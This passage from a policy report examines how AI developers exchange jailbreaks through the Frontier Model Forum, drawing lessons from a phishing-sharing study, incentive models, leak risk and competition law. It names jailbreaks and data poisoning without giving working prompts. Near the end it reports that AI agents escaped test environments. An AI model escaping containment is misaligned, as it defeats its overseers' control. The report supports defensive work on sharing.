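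The organisation would hold working attacks on many models, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. It might also struggle with the number of reports. Participants at a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026) said that AI-assisted discovery was already increasing the work of checking and repairing software flaws. Jailbreaks could take even longer to check, since staff would have to run each one several times on several models and might need a biologist to judge the answers.

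FLARE-AI also can't override agreements that researchers have signed. If a participant in Anthropic's biology bounty found a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models, they would still need Anthropic's consent before sending it through FLARE-AI.

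## The exchange of jailbreaks between AI companies

When a researcher reports a jailbreak to one developer in confidence, other developers depend on that developer to share it. The main channel for sharing is run by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the November 2026 severity framework. In May 2026, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

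### The agreement of March 2025

All the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025). Before that, the Forum had briefed members on one another's publications, including several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. The agreement gives companies legal cover to share attacks they don't intend to publish. It covers three categories:

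- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means tampering with training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them. Members can share who is behind an attempt and how it works.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

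The Forum limits the exchange to serious risks to national security and public safety. The bookshop's quiz trick, which extracts the ending of a novel, would qualify only if it also extracted information that posed such a risk.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 briefing, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all related to safety or security. A member may use a jailbreak shared by a rival to improve its filters, test its models or generate synthetic training data that closes a known gap. This last use resembles the proliferation step in rapid response, so even one shared prompt per technique could be valuable.

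These limits help protect trade secrets, because a working jailbreak can reveal how a rival's filter makes decisions. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It doesn't explain how it checks that members keep to the permitted uses.

### What the members have exchanged

In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. It didn't specify whether the repositories contain complete prompts, descriptions or both. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that have both harmless and harmful uses. These could help members reduce false positives as well as block attacks.

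The update doesn't include the number of jailbreaks, the companies that contributed them or the time between finding a jailbreak and sharing it. It also has no measurements of how well any defence worked before and after its developer received shared examples. In May, the Forum wrote that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but gave no example. The Forum has good reason to keep the attacks secret, but it could publish the typical delay between finding and sharing them without helping attackers.

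Outside tests don't fill this gap. In July 2026, 16 months after the announcement, FAR.AI found Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro far easier to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All three developers belong to the Forum, so membership hadn't made their models equally robust. But Google may have received useful examples and chosen weaker safeguards anyway. Alongside the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use. If Gemini lacked some of those defences, more jailbreak examples wouldn't have replaced them.

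### What phishing cost when companies did not share

The closest measurement of what companies lose by not sharing comes from phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank's website to steal passwords. Banks hire specialist companies to get these sites taken down. In 2008, these companies didn't share their lists of known sites with each other, so a site could stay online because the company hired to remove it didn't know about it, even though a competitor did.

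Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, studied six months of lists of phishing sites from several sources, including two take-down companies. They monitored when each site disappeared and compared the sites that the responsible company knew about with those it discovered late or never. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* reports that each company had about 50 to 100 banks as clients. More than a third of the pages imitating those banks were unknown to the company hired to protect them.

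*Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, reports that phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of them, and two days longer on average when it learned of them late. According to Harvard Magazine, a site typically deceived 20 people a day, so five extra days would mean about 100 more victims.

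*Co-operating to tackle “phishing”* (Clayton, 2008) gives figures for one company whose brand criminals imitated. Fake sites on free hosting services lasted 4.3 hours on average if the company knew about them (240 sites) and 114.7 hours if it didn't (155 sites). A few long-lived sites raise the second average a lot, since half of the unknown sites were gone within 29 hours. Even so, finding the sites was a much bigger problem than removing them, and this may also be true of jailbreaks.

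Clayton also estimated how much money the fake sites put at risk over the six months.

| | Banks protected by company A | Banks protected by company B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate without sharing | $276 million | $32 million |
| Estimate with sharing | $113 million | $28.5 million |
| Reduction | 59% | 11% |

The final study estimated that not sharing cost these two companies' clients $326 million a year. The researchers called their financial model "rough and ready". It calculates losses from how long sites stayed online, but a site that a take-down company never noticed may also have attracted fewer victims, which would make the estimate too high. On the other hand, it covers only two of the companies in the business.

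Company A's clients would have received about 98% of the benefit from sharing. Company B seemed to have a better list, though Clayton suspected that B missed fewer sites partly because its client banks were smaller.

### Where jailbreaks differ from phishing sites

Removing a phishing site protects everyone at once, but each developer has to repair its own model against a jailbreak, and the repair may fail when attackers change the wording. Sharing could therefore prevent a smaller share of the harm from jailbreaks than it would have from phishing sites, even if it shortened the time to discovery as much.

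A leaked list of working jailbreaks is more serious than a leaked list of phishing websites, because criminals can use the jailbreaks but gain little from other criminals' fake websites. A company that shared its phishing list mainly gave away the results of its detection work, but an AI company that shares a jailbreak of its own model also tells its competitors exactly how to attack it.

Shared jailbreaks also take more work to check than reported phishing sites. Anyone can open a website and see whether it imitates a bank, but a developer has to test each jailbreak on its own model, and some won't work on that model.

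The phishing study's method would still work for jailbreaks. The Forum could record when each member received an attack, run the attack on every member's models each day and note when it stopped working. Comparing members that had received the attack with those that hadn't would show how much sharing speeds up repairs. Deliberately delaying some reports would be dangerous, but members could use the delays that occur anyway for this comparison.

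### Why companies hold back

Eric Olson, a vice president at the security company Cyveillance, objected to Moore and Clayton's proposal in a comment on their blog post. He argued that if the best take-down companies had to give away data they had collected at great expense, they would stop investing in it and leave the business. AI developers could make the same argument. OpenAI spent heavily on GPT-Red, and a competitor that received GPT-Red's attacks would get some of the benefit for free.

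A simple calculation shows when a company would share voluntarily. Suppose that n companies each hold one jailbreak that the others lack. Sharing it costs its owner c in staff time, risk and lost advantage, and each jailbreak that company i receives is worth vᵢ to it. If everyone shares, company i gains

$$U_i=(n-1)v_i-c$$

If six companies each share one jailbreak with the others, and a company gains 3 from each jailbreak it receives but loses 5 by sharing its own, each company's net gain is 10. A company that shares nothing while the other five share theirs gains 15, so each has a reason to withhold its jailbreak, but if they all do this, none of them gains anything.

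Clayton suggested that take-down companies could form a club to keep new competitors from benefiting without contributing. If the club also excluded members that gave nothing, a company that didn't share would earn 0 instead of 15, and sharing would become the better choice. But each company would still need some assurance that the others would contribute, because the first to share could lose 5 if no others followed. The Forum's published descriptions mention no minimum contribution.

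Even a strict club might not attract the company with the strongest model. The Gray Swan competition showed that attacks that work on robust models often work on weaker ones, but the reverse is less common. If each jailbreak the strongest company received were worth only 0.8 to it, the company would lose 1 by joining. It would need another reason to share, such as the fear that a disaster involving a competitor's model would lead to restrictions on the whole industry.

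Companies may also worry about lawsuits. A company that shares a jailbreak creates a record that it knew about the flaw, and so does a company that receives one and does nothing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing becomes much less useful if members expect it to lead to penalties or legal claims. It also warns against requiring companies to report to regulators because they participate, since they would then share less. This concern is realistic, though the Forum represents the companies that would have to report. A private exchange also gives the public no assurance that a company has fixed a flaw it knows about.

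The suspension of Fable 5 must have increased this concern. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the agreement, yet Amazon's report contributed to the withdrawal of Anthropic's newest model. The agreement limits how members use information they receive from the exchange, so it presumably would not restrict what Amazon did with a flaw its own researchers had found in a public product.

Competition law is a weaker reason for AI companies to withhold jailbreaks from each other. Officials worry about companies agreeing on prices, output or release dates, and a prompt that defeats a filter has little to do with any of these. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department said in a 2014 policy statement that well-designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In September 2026, the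 Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any leading AI company with a specific worry, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

Some doubt remains, because official guidance doesn't stop private parties from suing. The Forum's third category is also riskier than its first, because a company that describes an unreleased model's abilities may reveal its product plans, which competitors are not supposed to coordinate. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has been sceptical of a broader exemption for AI companies. He said that combining it with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect established companies from new competitors.

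### Developers outside the exchange

Those new competitors are mostly outside the Forum's exchange. SpaceXAI, Reflection and Zhipu AI are not among the six members listed in May 2026, and neither are the many small companies and university groups that release open-weight models. Meta has released open-weight models and is a member, so publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself exclude a developer.

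Small organizations outside the exchange probably have the most to gain from it. They can use published datasets, such as the one from Microsoft's email competition, but they don't get the attacks that companies consider too dangerous to publish.

In February 2026, the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build leading models. It was still working on this in May. Small developers therefore seem unlikely to join soon, although the Forum also plans to distribute safety tools too sensitive to publish.

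Leaks are a good reason for caution. If each recipient has a 2% chance per year of leaking the collection, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

$$P=1-(1-0.02)^n$$

This comes to 11% for six recipients and 45% for 30. The Forum could reduce the danger by giving new participants either the attacks that work on their own models or filters already trained on the full collection. The filters would help only companies that run online services.

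Keeping the group small has its own risks. The Mondaq article on competition law advises companies to consider whether a safety collaboration unfairly excludes rivals. An exchange that makes the six members' products safer but leaves smaller competitors exposed could draw a complaint on those grounds. Attackers can also choose whichever model is easiest to jailbreak, so better protection inside the Forum may send them to the models of companies outside it.

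Chinese developers are especially difficult to include in these exchanges. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee on 4 June that foreign rivals could copy the abilities of American models, without the safeguards, by training on their answers. He presented this as a threat to national security. Sharing jailbreaks with those rivals might make their models safer, but members that regard them as a threat are unlikely to do it.

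### Reports to the government

Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. He runs an existing channel, so he has an interest in this advice, but he is probably right that companies share more readily with people they already trust. He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies give to the government. Eight days later, the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5.

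On 30 June, when the government lifted those controls, Anthropic promised to notify officials when it identified significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. It also promised to share the safeguards it built in response, so that the government could test them independently. This would address part of the problem in June, when the two sides couldn't be sure they were discussing the same evidence.

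The promise has no deadline beyond acting "quickly", and Anthropic didn't define "significant", though a shared severity scale could define it. Anthropic also didn't say whether it would report jailbreaks it learned about from competitors. If it did, those competitors might stop sharing their worst flaws with it, particularly after seeing what happened to Fable 5. Otherwise, officials might not hear about a jailbreak that affected several companies. The Frontier Model Forum told a NIST workshop, in slides with the same title as its May briefing, that it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

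Anthropic also promised to take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that President Trump ordered on 2 June. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly run the clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle. Participation is voluntary. Gold Eagle's staff check reports, remove duplicates and help software companies release fixes.

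Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI models find in ordinary software, such as a bug in a bank's payment system, and not jailbreaks of the models. An attacker might jailbreak a model to find such a bug, but other developers wouldn't learn from a report of the bug how the attacker got past the model's safeguards. The government would therefore have to expand Gold Eagle's purpose before it could replace an exchange of jailbreaks.

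In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), which would come closer to such an exchange. Companies in banking, electricity and other industries already use such centres to warn one another about attacks. It is unclear whether the AI centre has begun work, or whether it would cover jailbreaks as well as attacks on computer networks.

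It is still unclear who would run a jailbreak exchange. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, August 2026) described a report urging the government to classify AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of protecting it. This would give AI companies access to more federal security services. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, November 2026) reported that CISA had been absent from public discussions of President Trump's new AI task force. Experts told Geller that without the agency, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

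According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards under which AI companies would report safety incidents and exchange cybersecurity information. Officials might want firm deadlines because OpenAI and other companies often took weeks or months to disclose that their AI agents had escaped test environments, and sometimes did so only after outside researchers had noticed.

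Any new arrangement may also depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits and competition claims when they share threat information. Mondaq gave its expiry date as 30 September 2026, but by mid-November CNA reported that it would expire in December, so Congress had evidently extended it briefly. The law was designed for threats to computer systems. It may cover a jailbreak that helps someone write an exploit, but it is much less clear that it covers one about biological weapons. Companies would need separate legal protection to share biological weapons jailbreaks, which are among the most dangerous to leave unfixed.
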